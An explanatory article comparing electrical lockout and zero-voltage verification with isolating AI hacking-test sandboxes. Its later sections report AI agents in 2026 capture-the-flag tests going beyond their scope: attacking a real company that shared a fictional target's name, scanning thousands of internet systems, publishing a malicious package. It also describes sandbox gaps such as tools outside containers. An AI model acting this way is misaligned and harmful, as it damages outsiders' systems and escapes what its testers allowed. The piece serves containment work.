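# Verifying isolation before work: electrical lockout rules and AI test environments

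## Electrical isolation and AI sandboxes: the background

Some work is safe only while a connection is absent. An electrician replacing a motor's terminals relies on them being cut off from the power supply, just as a team having an AI model practise hacking relies on the practice network being cut off from anyone else's computers. Both can be wrong without noticing, because the motor can be silent, or the test can run normally, while the connection is still there.

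The electrical trades have a formal procedure in which a worker disconnects the equipment, locks the disconnect open and checks that the disconnection worked before anyone touches the equipment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal regulator of workplace safety, made this practice a general rule in 1989. Hacking tests on AI models are much newer, and in 2026 several of them reached real systems on the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the large AI developer Anthropic, contrasts access that a misconfiguration had left open with access that testers had granted on purpose. Where a test depends on a connection being blocked, some of the electrician's checks may be worth borrowing, but choosing them takes some care because the two settings are less alike than they first appear.

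### Hazardous energy, locks and tags

OSHA wrote *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989) to stop machines from starting up, or releasing energy, while people maintain them. Hazardous energy is any energy that could injure someone doing this work. The current text of the rule, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, lists electrical, mechanical, hydraulic, pneumatic, chemical and thermal sources. It counts a machine as "energized" if it is connected to an energy source or contains residual or stored energy. A disconnected machine can still kill someone, because a capacitor can hold its charge after the switch is opened.

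Isolation means that no usable path connects the thing being worked on to what could cause harm. A worker isolates equipment with an energy-isolating device, a mechanical device that physically prevents energy from passing, such as a disconnect switch, a manually operated circuit breaker, or a valve in a pipe. OSHA's definition excludes push buttons and selector switches, which act on a control circuit and leave the supply connected.

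Lockout means holding an isolating device in its safe position with a lock, so that nobody can re-energise the equipment until the lock is removed. The lock must be strong enough that forcing it off takes excessive force or a tool such as bolt cutters. Tagout means attaching a warning tag to the device. The tag prohibits operation but doesn't physically prevent it, so OSHA prefers locks. If a device can take a lock, the employer must use one unless they can demonstrate that tags will protect people equally well, which involves extra measures such as opening a second disconnect or removing part of the circuit. Since January 1990, OSHA has also required employers who install or overhaul a machine to fit it with isolating devices that accept a lock.

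The rule centres on the "authorized employee", who locks out or tags out a machine to service it. Only the authorized employees doing the servicing may apply the locks, so a supervisor who is not working on the machine cannot do it for them. An "affected employee" operates the machine or works in the area around it. OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial*, a plain-English guide for the agency's own staff, adds "other employees", who may only be nearby but must learn never to restart a locked-out machine. The authorized employee must follow a fixed order of steps, and the last step before work begins is to verify that the isolation has succeeded.

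The lockout rule covers machines that start or release energy unexpectedly. Subpart S, the electrical part of the same regulations, covers the danger of shock from working on or near electrical conductors. So although the vocabulary of locks and tags comes from the lockout rule, the rules for a conductor that someone is about to touch come mainly from subpart S.

### Agents, evaluations and sandboxes

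An AI agent is an AI model that runs code and uses tools over many steps. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, often for hours. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A common evaluation of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag exercise, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The model is given a fictional scenario and told that a secret piece of text, the flag, is on another machine on the network. It must break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find.

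These exercises have grown quickly in number. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges. When it searched in July 2026 for runs in which a model might have had internet access, it had 141,006 runs to review. Single runs can also be too long for a person to watch comfortably. Those that went wrong at Anthropic each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to the company's later assessment.

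Developers usually run such tests with some of the model's safeguards removed. A released model normally works alongside classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous activity. If a classifier stops the model halfway through an attack, the testers learn more about the classifier than about the model. OpenAI (2026) gives this reason for switching off its production classifiers, since it wants to estimate the most a model can do in a cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, gives much the same reason in its *Incident Report*. Anthropic sometimes goes further and tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety training of the released model.

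The argument is reasonable, because a test that understates a model's abilities could lead a developer to release the model with safeguards that are too weak. But removing the filters means relying on the remaining protections, and Anthropic itself says that testing this way is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. In *How we contain Claude across products*, the company distinguishes training, prompts and classifiers, which shape what an agent tends to do, from the environment, which limits what it can reach.

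OSHA's rule has a trigger that looks similar, though the comparison is an inference and appears in neither literature. The lockout rule generally does not apply during normal production, when a machine's guards protect the people around it. It applies when someone has to remove or bypass a guard, or put part of their body where the machine does its work. On this reading, a capability test with the classifiers off is like a machine with its guard off, so protection depends on isolation.

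AI tests are usually isolated with a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what code or an agent inside it can reach and change. The model itself often runs outside the sandbox. In Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, both the model and a controlling program are outside. The program sends commands into the sandbox, which contains the agent's work, when the model requests them.

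AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling** concerns which tools the model may use, and whether it can run code at all. A model whose only tool is a calculator can do little harm, however open the network around it.
- **Host** concerns the computer on which the sandbox runs. Isolation here keeps an agent from breaking out into that computer or tampering with it. AISI supports containers, which are light and share the core of the host's operating system, and virtual machines, which imitate a whole separate computer and which AISI recommends for high-risk tests.
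- **Network** concerns the agent's dealings with external systems, the internet included.

Isolating a sandbox on one axis does not isolate it on the others. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the current documentation for Inspect, describes a setting that removes all network access, but only for processes inside the container. A web-search tool runs outside the container and can still reach the internet, so a test showing that the container's network is closed would not show that the agent is offline. On the host axis, an agent that can write to a folder on the host computer could alter the files that define later sandboxes and give them more privileges than intended, so Inspect blocks such folders unless the user overrides the block. In AISI's own incident of July 2026, the sandbox was open on the network axis but not on the host axis. No agent broke out of its virtual machine, because the testers had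 allowed internet access from the start.

Egress is network traffic leaving an environment by any route, including a direct connection or an intermediate server that forwards requests. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. Credentials do not fit neatly on any of AISI's three axes. Once an agent has a route to a system, a credential may let it do things there that it otherwise could not. Anthropic prefers to keep credentials out of the sandbox altogether, since an agent cannot leak a key that never entered it. This protection works whether the attempt stems from a careless user, an inventive model or an outside attacker. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop computers, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's own password store, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs.

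### How the two settings line up

OSHA's rule and AISI's guidance do not refer to each other, so any pairing of their terms is an inference. In the pairing used here, the energy source corresponds to any outside system the test is not supposed to touch, such as a company's server or a public software library. The conductor corresponds to the route by which an agent could reach that system, such as a network connection, a tool or a shared folder. The worker corresponds to whoever is harmed if the route turns out to be open.

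For checking isolation, it is more useful to compare the electrical supply to the systems outside the sandbox than to the agent, because this puts the tester in the right place. An electrician tests at the conductor, on the near side of the break, to see whether the supply is still present there. Someone checking a sandbox would likewise test from inside it to see whether anything outside responds. The comparison does not match the direction of harm, which travels from the source to the worker on a switchboard but from the agent to the outside world in a sandbox. For some purposes it is therefore better to compare the supply to the agent, above all when the agent is itself searching for a way out.

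Credentials fit the electrical analogy less well. Their closest equivalent is probably stored energy, which also remains after disconnection. But unlike a charged capacitor, which is dangerous with no supply attached, a password in a fully closed sandbox does nothing until a route opens.

Comparing AI sandboxes with electrical lockout can help people find checks, but it doesn't show that the checks work. People can use an electrical rule to think of a question that nobody has asked about a sandbox. Whether acting on the answer would make the sandbox safer depends on how networks, software and agents behave. A long record of lockout preventing injuries would not be evidence that a similar-looking step works on a computer network.

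### Who is protected

The comparison is first strained by the role of the worker, because under OSHA's lockout rule the person who could be hurt controls the safeguard. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent injury to employees, and its procedures follow from that. Each lock identifies the worker who applied it, and that worker must be the one to remove it, with a narrow exception for someone who has left the site. When a crew services a machine, each member puts a personal lock on a shared lockbox or similar device and removes it only on stopping work, so the machine stays off until everyone has finished. OSHA exempts plug-in equipment if unplugging it removes the hazard and the person doing the work has exclusive control of the plug.

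The people who set up a sandbox are in a different position, although they do have something of their own to protect. When AISI released its toolkit, it said its main concern at the time was agents accidentally damaging infrastructure. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox for its web-based product protects the company's own systems and keeps customers apart from one another. But in the hacking tests that went wrong in 2026, the agents broke into or targeted systems belonging to strangers. Anthropic at first reported unauthorised access to three organisations and later found a fourth incident. It managed to reach two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

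An electrician who skips a check risks their own life, while a tester who skips one mostly risks other people's systems. A procedure that relies on the worker's instinct for self-preservation will probably be less effective in a sandbox, so someone else has to give testers a reason to follow it. The closest electrical counterpart to an outsider whose systems are at risk may be the affected employee, who works near the machine but holds no lock. Affected employees have a right to be told about the lockout before the locks go on and again after they come off, whereas the organisations that the AI agents reached had no notice that a test was taking place.

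## The electrical procedure from shutdown to first touch

Three US documents describe what an electrician must do between switching equipment off and touching its conductors. OSHA's lockout rule gives a sequence for every kind of hazardous energy. OSHA's *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), a section of subpart S, adds duties for electrical conductors. The third, NFPA 70E, is a workplace electrical safety standard that the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body, first developed at OSHA's request. Employers use it to help them comply with subpart S.

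The current edition of NFPA 70E is the fourteenth, dated 2027. It was out by August 2026, when Rice summarised its changes in *NFPA 70E 2027* for Grace Technologies, a maker of electrical safety devices. Section 120.6 gives the procedure for making a circuit safe to touch. Older training material may cite section 120.5, because the number changed in the 2024 edition, according to e-Hazard's *What Changes Were Adopted by NFPA 70E in 2024?*. The procedure is still numbered 120.6 in *2027 NFPA 70E Update* by Phillips (2026), who sits on the committee that writes the standard. Phillips reports new exceptions to the voltage test but no change in the order of the steps.

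### The order of the steps

OSHA's lockout rule has six steps. Before anyone turns the machine off, the authorized employee must know the type and amount of energy it uses, the harm that energy could do and how to control it. Someone then shuts the machine down in an orderly way, so that stopping it doesn't create another hazard. Next, a worker finds and operates every device needed to isolate the machine, and authorized employees fix a lock or tag to each one. They then release or restrain any stored energy. If that energy could build up again to a dangerous level, they have to keep verifying isolation until the work is finished or it can no longer do so. Finally, before work starts, the authorized employee verifies that the machine is isolated and de-energized.

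OSHA leaves the details of this verification to the employer's written procedure, but Subpart S is more specific about conductors. It requires the electrician to disconnect the equipment from every source of electrical energy. Neither a push button nor an interlock, such as a door switch that stops the machine, may be the only means of disconnection. The electrician must also discharge any capacitor that could hurt someone. Each disconnecting switch normally gets both a lock and a tag, and workers must treat the disconnected conductors as live until at least one of these is attached. A qualified person then checks that the equipment cannot be restarted, usually by operating its controls, and tests the exposed parts for voltage.

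NFPA 70E divides the same work into eight steps. *Five Steps for Creating an Electrically Safe Work Condition*, a 2022 article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M, applies them to a 480-volt switchboard. The table lists the steps beside OSHA's duties. The pairing of steps with duties is an inference, as are most of the failures in the last column.

| NFPA 70E step | Closest OSHA duty | Failure it catches |
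|---|---|---|
| 1. Find every possible source of supply, using drawings and labels | Know the energy and how to control it | A second supply that nobody had noticed |
| 2. Shut down the loads, then open the disconnecting device for each source | Orderly shutdown; disconnection from all sources | A switch opened under heavy current; a supply left connected |
| 3. Where possible, look at the switch blades, or withdraw the breaker | No specific duty | A handle that moved while the contacts stayed closed |
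| 4. Discharge stored electrical energy | Discharge capacitors | A capacitor still charged behind an open switch |
| 5. Block or release other stored energy | Block or relieve it | A spring or a turning pump that makes the circuit live again |
| 6. Apply locks and tags | Lock and tag each disconnecting device | Another person closing the switch |
| 7. Test each phase conductor for voltage, and test the tester | Measure the exposed parts | The wrong switch, an unknown supply, or a mistake in an earlier step |
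| 8. Connect temporary grounds where necessary | No general duty | Voltage that appears after the test |

The lockout rule requires workers to deal with stored energy after applying locks, whereas subpart S and NFPA 70E put this step before locking. In all three documents, the voltage test or other verification comes after both steps. OSHA accepts a lockout-rule procedure for electrical work if it addresses electrical hazards, includes the voltage measurement, and adds a safety measure wherever a tag replaces a lock.

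People have died because a list of supply sources was incomplete. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated the death of a millwright who was repairing a debarker, a machine that strips bark from logs. According to NIOSH's *Using Lockout and Tagout Procedures to Prevent Injury and Death during Machine Maintenance*, making the debarker safe required disconnecting six electrical supplies and one compressed-air supply, then bleeding the air lines. The millwright locked out two of the electrical supplies. The automatic controls still had power, and the machine's feed rolls closed on his head. He had general lockout training, but his employer's procedures did not say where the debarker's disconnects were.

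Locks mainly protect workers from other people's actions. NIOSH's *Preventing Worker Deaths from Uncontrolled Release of Electrical, Mechanical, and Other Types* (1999) describes a death in a contractor's crew at a power plant. The breaker for a 6.9-kilovolt busbar, a heavy conductor that supplies several circuits, was open and tagged but not locked, which the plant's procedures allowed. Plant staff then re-energised the busbar without the crew's knowledge. A wireman wiping down the compartments touched two of its terminals and died. A lock would probably have prevented this, and a voltage test just before he reached in would have shown that the terminals were live.

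However, a lock holds a device in whatever position it was left. The British Columbia Forest Safety Council's safety alert *Lockout Verified* (2021) describes two workers who each locked the main air valve of a log-processing line. The valve was open, so the locks held the air supply on. A supervisor verified and documented both lockouts, and a different supervisor later found the mistake during a safety check. Besides checking the locks and signatures, someone needed to check the valve's position or test the line for pressure.

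### Trying the controls and measuring the voltage

OSHA requires two checks on electrical equipment, which are easy to confuse because both come at the end of the procedure and both seem to show that the power is off. In the first, often called the try-out, a qualified person presses the start button or operates the other controls to confirm that the machine will not start. In the second, a qualified person uses a test instrument to confirm that the circuit parts workers could touch carry no voltage.

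The try-out usually reveals when someone has opened the disconnect for the wrong machine, which is a common mistake. If an electrician means to isolate pump 3 but locks out pump 4, pump 3 will usually start when someone presses its button. But a machine can also stay still because of a blown control fuse, a tripped overload relay or an open guard door, and any of these can leave dangerous voltage on the conductors.

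A large motor may contain a space heater that keeps its windings dry while it stands idle. EC&M warns that heaters like this may draw their power from a nearby panelboard, separately from the equipment they heat. If an electrician opens and locks the disconnect of such a motor and presses start, nothing happens and the motor passes the try-out, but the heater's wires in the same enclosure are still live. The electrician can discover this safely only by testing those wires with a meter. Six readings of zero volts on the motor's own terminals wouldn't reveal it, which is why OSHA's duty to test extends to all the parts to which employees will be exposed.

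OSHA also requires the voltage test to cover backfeed and induced voltage. Backfeed is voltage that reaches a circuit from an unexpected direction, often from the equipment the circuit normally supplies. EC&M describes liquid flowing backwards through a pump and turning its motor, which then works as a generator. This has severely injured a worker. A standby generator can also start by itself and supply a switchboard through an automatic transfer switch while the normal supply is locked off. Induced voltage appears on a disconnected conductor because it runs close to a live one. The electrician can't learn much from the try-out in any of these cases.

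The try-out can catch mistakes that the voltage test misses, because it gives some evidence about whether the controls could energize a conductor that is dead now. Suppose the electrician has locked the wrong disconnect while the motor is off. The motor's contactor, the electrically operated switch that starts and stops it, is open, so a meter correctly reads zero at the motor's terminals. But a timer or a float switch in a tank could close the contactor a minute later, while the electrician's hands are on the terminals. Pressing the start button during the try-out would have closed it at once and exposed the mistake.

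Trying the controls is dangerous if anyone is inside the machine. According to NIOSH, an operator at a concrete pipe factory shut off a mixer at the breaker, then went to make a phone call before checking it. A worker who didn't know this moved the breaker switch, apparently thinking he was turning the mixer off, and turned it back on. He climbed in to clean it without trying the switch beside it. When the operator came back and pressed that switch to confirm that the mixer was dead, it started, and the worker later died. A lock on the breaker would have stopped the worker from moving the switch, and trying the controls before he climbed in would have revealed the mistake while no one was inside.

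Procedures also differ on the timing of the try-out. OSHA lists it after the locks. In SLAC's *Zero-voltage Verification Procedure* (2026), from a US physics laboratory, the electrical worker tries the equipment after opening the disconnect and before anyone applies a lock. An early try-out reveals sooner that the worker opened the wrong switch, while a later one tests the equipment in the state that workers will rely on. SLAC does not treat a failed start as proof of safety. Even after the try-out, the locks and the discharge of stored energy, SLAC describes the equipment as "de-energized but not yet in an electrically safe condition" until the equipment passes the voltage test.

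### What a reading of zero means

A meter that shows 480 volts has detected something. If it shows zero, the conductor may be dead, but the meter may also have a flat battery, a broken lead or the wrong setting, or its probe may be touching paint instead of bare metal. This is a problem for a safety test because many of the ways a meter can fail produce the reading the electrician is hoping for.

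The live-dead-live test deals with much of this problem. The electrician first tests the meter on a source known to be live and confirms that it reads correctly. They then test the isolated conductors, and return to the known source to confirm that the meter still works. Experimental scientists would call the readings on the known source positive controls, which are tests on a case known to give a positive result. They show that the test can detect what it is looking for. The source can be another live circuit or a proving unit, a small device that produces a known voltage. EC&M's electrician uses a proving unit and gets 0 volts on every measurement of the switchboard, but doesn't accept the result until the meter has passed again.

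The electrician checks the meter again afterwards because it can fail between the first check and the measurement. A battery can run down, or a lead can break as the electrician moves from one panel to another. A meter that works both before and after could still have failed briefly in between, but this is much less likely.

Meters with faults like these have been sold. *Digital Clamp Meters Recalled by Klein Tools* (2016), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), covers about 114,000 meters that could give a wrong voltage reading and lead the user to believe that the power was off. Nobody had reported an injury. Fluke, a manufacturer of test instruments, recalled some of its clamp meters because the circuit board might not be properly fastened to the socket for the test leads. The meter could then show a low voltage, or none, on a circuit with a dangerous one. Such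 a loose connection might well be intermittent, so a single check beforehand could miss it. According to Live Science's *Extech Instruments Recalls Digital Clamp and Multimeters due to Electrocution Hazard*, another 5,100 instruments could misread when the battery ran low, which might happen only partway through a job.

The largest of these recalls concern non-contact testers, which are pen-shaped devices that light up near a live wire. CPSC's *Southwire Recalls Voltage Detectors Due to Shock and Burn Hazards* (2016) covers about 1.2 million testers, sold over more than two and a half years, that could show "no voltage" on live wires. One user got a shock and fell off a ladder. CPSC's *Non-Contact Voltage Testers Recalled by Klein Tools Due to Shock Hazard* (2021) covers about 1.69 million more, with an on/off button that could stick and stop the tester from working properly. Klein knew of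 two malfunctions, including one shock injury. The recalls show that false zeros happen, but not how often, because CPSC does not say how many of the recalled testers were faulty.

A non-contact tester can miss a live conductor even when it is working properly. The Daily Reporter (2026) advises electricians not to rely on one for this test, at least below 1,000 volts, because it works only on alternating current and cannot detect voltage through a metal jacket or shielding. The NFPA 70E committee's draft revisions for the 2027 edition call these instruments unsuitable for showing that voltage is absent, for the more basic reason that they need a minimum voltage to operate (NFPA, 2024). The standard allows them above 1,000 volts, but the draft describes this as testing for the absence of "detectable voltage". An electrician could correctly perform a live-dead-live test with one of these instruments,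 using a strong source, and still miss a weaker voltage on the conductor.

The known source has to resemble the circuit being tested. SLAC requires the meter to be checked on an alternating-current source before and after testing an alternating-current circuit, and on a direct-current source for a direct-current one. Otherwise a meter might work on the known source in one mode and then read zero on a live circuit in the other. Checking the meter on a known source will not reveal that the electrician has put the probes on the wrong terminals.

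OSHA requires a check of the test instrument immediately before and immediately after the test only if the circuit is over 600 volts, nominal. NFPA has required the check from 50 volts upwards since the 2009 edition of its standard, according to Reliable Plant, an industrial maintenance publication. Panduit, which sells voltage testers, describes the check as part of step 7 of section 120.6, where an exception also allows a permanently mounted tester.

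Much industrial equipment in the US runs at 480 volts, and an employer can comply with this part of OSHA's rule without checking that the tester works before using it on that equipment. The clamp meters that Klein recalled in 2016 measure only up to 600 volts, so under OSHA's rule an employer could have relied on one for any circuit within its range without first checking it on a known source. NFPA's threshold seems more suitable, since a broken meter is just as unreliable at 480 volts as at 4,800.

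In a few circuits, a correct reading of zero volts doesn't prove that the equipment is safe to touch. Phillips explains that the secondary side of a current transformer, which supplies meters and protective relays, can have very little voltage while carrying a hazardous current. Some airfield lighting circuits are similar. The 2027 edition therefore requires additional tests, such as a test for the absence of current, if a voltage test alone doesn't show that the equipment is de-energised. So the electrician has to know the type of circuit before choosing the instrument.

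### A 480-volt motor circuit

Suppose an electrician has to replace the starter of a 480-volt, three-phase pump motor. The starter is the box that contains the contactor. It has incoming terminals from the disconnect and outgoing terminals to the motor. A three-phase supply has three live conductors, here called A, B and C, whose voltages rise and fall in turn.

The electrician checks the drawings and labels for every supply to the starter and finds two, the 480-volt supply and a separate one for the motor's space heater. They stop the pump normally, open both disconnects and look through the window of the main one to see that all three blades have moved. There are no capacitors to discharge. They close a valve so that water cannot run back through the pump and turn the motor, then put a lock and a tag on each disconnect and on the valve. With everyone clear of the pump, they press the start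 button, and the motor does not run.

The electrician is still wearing protective equipment, because the conductors count as live until the test is complete. Rubber insulating gloves protect against shock. A face shield and arc-rated clothing protect against an arc flash, an explosive release of heat when current jumps through the air. On EC&M's switchboard, an arc flash could deliver 2.6 calories per square centimetre at 18 inches, and 1.2 is enough to start a second-degree burn. Other equipment has its own figures on its warning label. The meter and its leads also need a suitable rating, so that a surge is less likely to cause an arc inside the meter.

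After opening the cover, the electrician takes the following readings at the incoming terminals. The middle column assumes a supply with a grounded neutral, where the voltage from each phase to ground is 480 divided by the square root of 3, or about 277 volts.

| Measurement | If the circuit were live | Reading needed before work |
|---|---|---|
| Known source, before | – | The known voltage |
| A to B | 480 V | 0 V |
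| B to C | 480 V | 0 V |
| C to A | 480 V | 0 V |
| A to ground | 277 V | 0 V |
| B to ground | 277 V | 0 V |
| C to ground | 277 V | 0 V |
| Known source, after | – | The known voltage |

The electrician takes six readings on the three conductors, three to ground and three between phases, because neither set is reliable alone. Suppose one blade of the disconnect has welded shut, leaving conductor A at 277 volts to ground. If a small transformer inside the starter links A to B, both conductors will be at roughly the same voltage. A meter between them will then read about zero, but the readings to ground will show the voltage. Now suppose the whole circuit is live, but the electrician's ground probe is touching a painted part of the enclosure. All three readings to ground could be zero, and only the readings between phases would show that the circuit is live.

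The electrician repeats the six readings at the outgoing terminals, because the motor could be generating a voltage if the valve leaks. They also test the heater's wires. They take off the gloves and face shield only after every reading is zero and the meter has passed its second check. If there were a risk of induced voltage, the electrician would also connect temporary grounds before starting work. EC&M's electrician found no such risk at the switchboard and didn't use them.

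If the meter failed its second check, none of its zero readings would count. The electrician would have to keep the protective equipment on, get another meter and repeat all the readings.

### What the injury records show

The best-known US figures come from NIOSH's review of deaths between 1982 and 1997. Of the 1,281 fatal incidents its investigators examined, 152 involved installing, maintaining, servicing or repairing equipment. NIOSH attributes 124 of these (82%) to a failure to fully de-energise, isolate, block or dissipate the energy. Another 17 (11%) involved a failure to lock and tag after de-energising, and 11 (7%) involved a failure to verify that the equipment was de-energised before starting work.

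A later count in NIOSH's guidance on lockout extends the period to 2006 and raises the number of deaths to 185. Failure to de-energise was a factor in 142 of them (77%) and failure to lock and tag in 31 (17%). The guidance gives no separate figure for verification.

Verification could probably have prevented more than the 11 deaths (7%) attributed to skipping it in the earlier review. The three counts add up to exactly 152, the total number of deaths, which suggests that NIOSH assigned a single factor to each death. If a worker left a supply connected and also failed to test for it, the death would presumably count as a failure to isolate, even though a proper test might have saved the worker. The 11 deaths are better read as the cases in which verification was the main thing missing.

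A voltage test helps only people who carry it out. NIOSH cites a 2008 study by Bulzacchelli and colleagues of 348 cases that OSHA investigated between 1984 and 1997. In more than half of them, nobody had attempted lockout, so a more careful voltage test at the end of the procedure would not have changed the outcome.

None of these figures is a rate. NIOSH's programme was active in only 20 states, and its cases include crushed and burned workers as well as electrocuted ones. The institute says there are no detailed national figures for deaths from uncontrolled hazardous energy. The counts also leave out jobs that went well, so nobody can use them to calculate how much skipping a step raises a worker's risk. Successful verification is especially hard to count, because when an electrician finds an unexpected 277 volts and goes to look for another disconnect, there is no death to investigate.

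Researchers have to watch ordinary work to learn how often people skip steps. For *Observation and analysis of 57 lockout procedures applied to machinery*, Poisson and Chinniah (2015) watched ordinary repairs and maintenance at eight sawmills in Quebec, so their findings don't depend on fatal accidents. They saw workers omit important steps, and some jobs went ahead with no lockout at all. The study was qualitative, and 57 lockouts in one industry are too few to estimate how often electricians elsewhere skip the voltage test.

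## Isolation compared with instructions, labels and switches

A motionless motor may be disconnected from its supply. It may also be connected but switched off, marked with a sign that reads "power off", or idle because a supervisor told everyone to leave it alone. These cases look the same, but the difference matters if someone leans on the start button, the sign is left over from last week, or a new worker hasn't heard the order.

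A system is isolated only when it has no connection to the hazard. Turning a control to "off" leaves the connection in place. A label may be wrong about whether the connection exists, and people may not follow an instruction not to use it. AI tests have software versions of all of these, and in 2026 several tests were labeled as isolated when they were not.

### Stop buttons and tags

OSHA does not count a stop button as an energy-isolating device, because the button acts only on a control circuit. Pressing it opens the motor's contactor, but full supply voltage still reaches the contactor. If a relay sticks or a control wire shorts, the contactor can close again without anyone touching the button. The safety publisher J. J. Keller says in its guide to the rule, *Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, that an emergency stop normally fails the definition for the same reason.

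OSHAcademy, a training provider, lists programmable logic controllers, the computers that run industrial machinery, among the excluded devices. A computer can command a machine to stop, and may do so very reliably, but the command does not isolate the machine.

Tags are weaker than locks because they mark the isolation but don't physically hold it in place. OSHA requires employers to warn workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". Even where OSHA accepts a tag without a lock, someone has to open the disconnect first, so a "power off" sign on a closed disconnect would not count as tagout.

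OSHA's examples of tag wording are "Do Not Start", "Do Not Open", "Do Not Close", "Do Not Energize" and "Do Not Operate". These are all orders rather than claims that the conductor is dead.

### Five ways to keep an agent offline

Nearly every safeguard in a sandbox would fail OSHA's definition if it were taken literally, because nearly all of them are software. Only an unplugged cable or a computer without network hardware would clearly pass. This standard is too strict for tests on rented cloud computers, whose users have no physical access to the hardware. It is more practical to ask whether a measure blocks the path regardless of what the agent tries, and who can undo it. The table applies these questions to five common measures. The pairings are inferences from OSHA's categories.

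| Measure | Closest electrical counterpart | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removed network route | An open disconnect | A second route remains, or someone restores the first |
| Firewall rule | A weaker disconnect that needs a working program to stay open | The rule misses some traffic, or the program isn't running |
| Setting called "offline" | A label, until someone traces what it does | It covers only some programs |
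| Prompt stating that there is no internet | A "power off" sign | The statement is false |
| Model trained to refuse | A worker trained to respect tags | The model misjudges the situation or carries on anyway |

A computer can send data to the internet only if it has a network connection and a route, which is an entry specifying where to send traffic for outside addresses. If the operators remove these, the agent cannot reach the internet directly, however many times it tries. This is the closest equivalent to an open disconnect. The lock corresponds to control over who can restore the route. If the agent can restore it, or a colleague's script does so automatically, the disconnect is open but unlocked. As with a machine that has two supplies, opening one disconnect is not enough if the agent can also get out through a proxy or a shared tool.

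A firewall leaves the network path in place and uses a program to drop forbidden traffic. It is better than a stop button because it acts on the traffic itself and does not need the agent's cooperation. But it protects only while the program runs, and only against traffic its rules cover. Reading a firewall rule is therefore not enough to tell whether it provides isolation.

A setting called "offline" might remove the network connection in one product but only stop one program from checking for updates in another. Inspect's no-network setting works as its developers intended, but it doesn't take the agent offline, because a web-search tool outside the container stays connected. Testers should treat such a setting as a label until they know which connections it closes.

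A prompt is the text that testers give a model at the start of a task. Writing "you have no internet access" in the prompt does not change the network, so if a connection is open, the agent can still use it.

Training a model to refuse harmful actions is more useful than a false label, since it may prevent harm when the network is open. However, it depends on the model's own choices, much as safety training depends on a worker's. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rate on a live network could be quite different. The improvement is large,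 but an electrical disconnect that failed in 30% of trials would be unacceptable.

In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cyber-security agency, similarly cautions testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular, a security company, builds and runs hacking tests for leading AI developers. Its tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, provided the clearest known case of a label without isolation.

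On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own hacking tests for similar cases on 23 July, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, unrelated to OpenAI's, among the 141,006 runs it first reviewed. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

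In all three incidents, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines in the exercise had live internet access, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about this access until the July review.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, again after being wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access. The earliest of the other incidents dated from April. At least some of Irregular's machines had therefore been open to the internet about six months before anyone noticed.

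The four incidents involved seven runs, four of them from a single incident. In that incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but Irregular had unknowingly given the company the same name as a real website's domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's live data.

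A more carefully chosen name might have spared that company, but the environment would still have been connected to the internet. In another incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into one company's application. In a third, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

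The first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, but this is not the rate at which isolation failed. Irregular says that in the exercise with the shared name, models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, even though internet access was enabled. Those runs would have looked the same with the connection closed. A tester who took them as evidence of isolation would have made the same mistake as an electrician who assumes a motor is isolated because it isn't running, when nobody has tried to start it.

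### Other developers and Irregular's account

On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. According to OpenAI (2026), the tests were meant to be isolated and the models had been told they had no internet access. Here too, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a model exploited the real website.

Meta followed on 5 August, according to US Senator Blunt Rochester's letter to the company (2026). Its model Muse Spark 1.1 had compromised an outside organisation during one of Irregular's tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta's model had also confused a fictitious company with a real one of the same name.

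Two days later, Irregular would not tell a reporter whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Gemini stopped each time it determined that the company was real, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026). Google had known about the cases since July but had not thought they warranted public disclosure. Irregular then confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

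Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company's account from August, attributes the shared name to human error. Its engineers normally check that a fictional name does not match a real company or website, but they missed this domain because it was not widely known. The model's instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target and did not direct it to the real domain. Irregular also says that models from several of its customers were involved in this incident.

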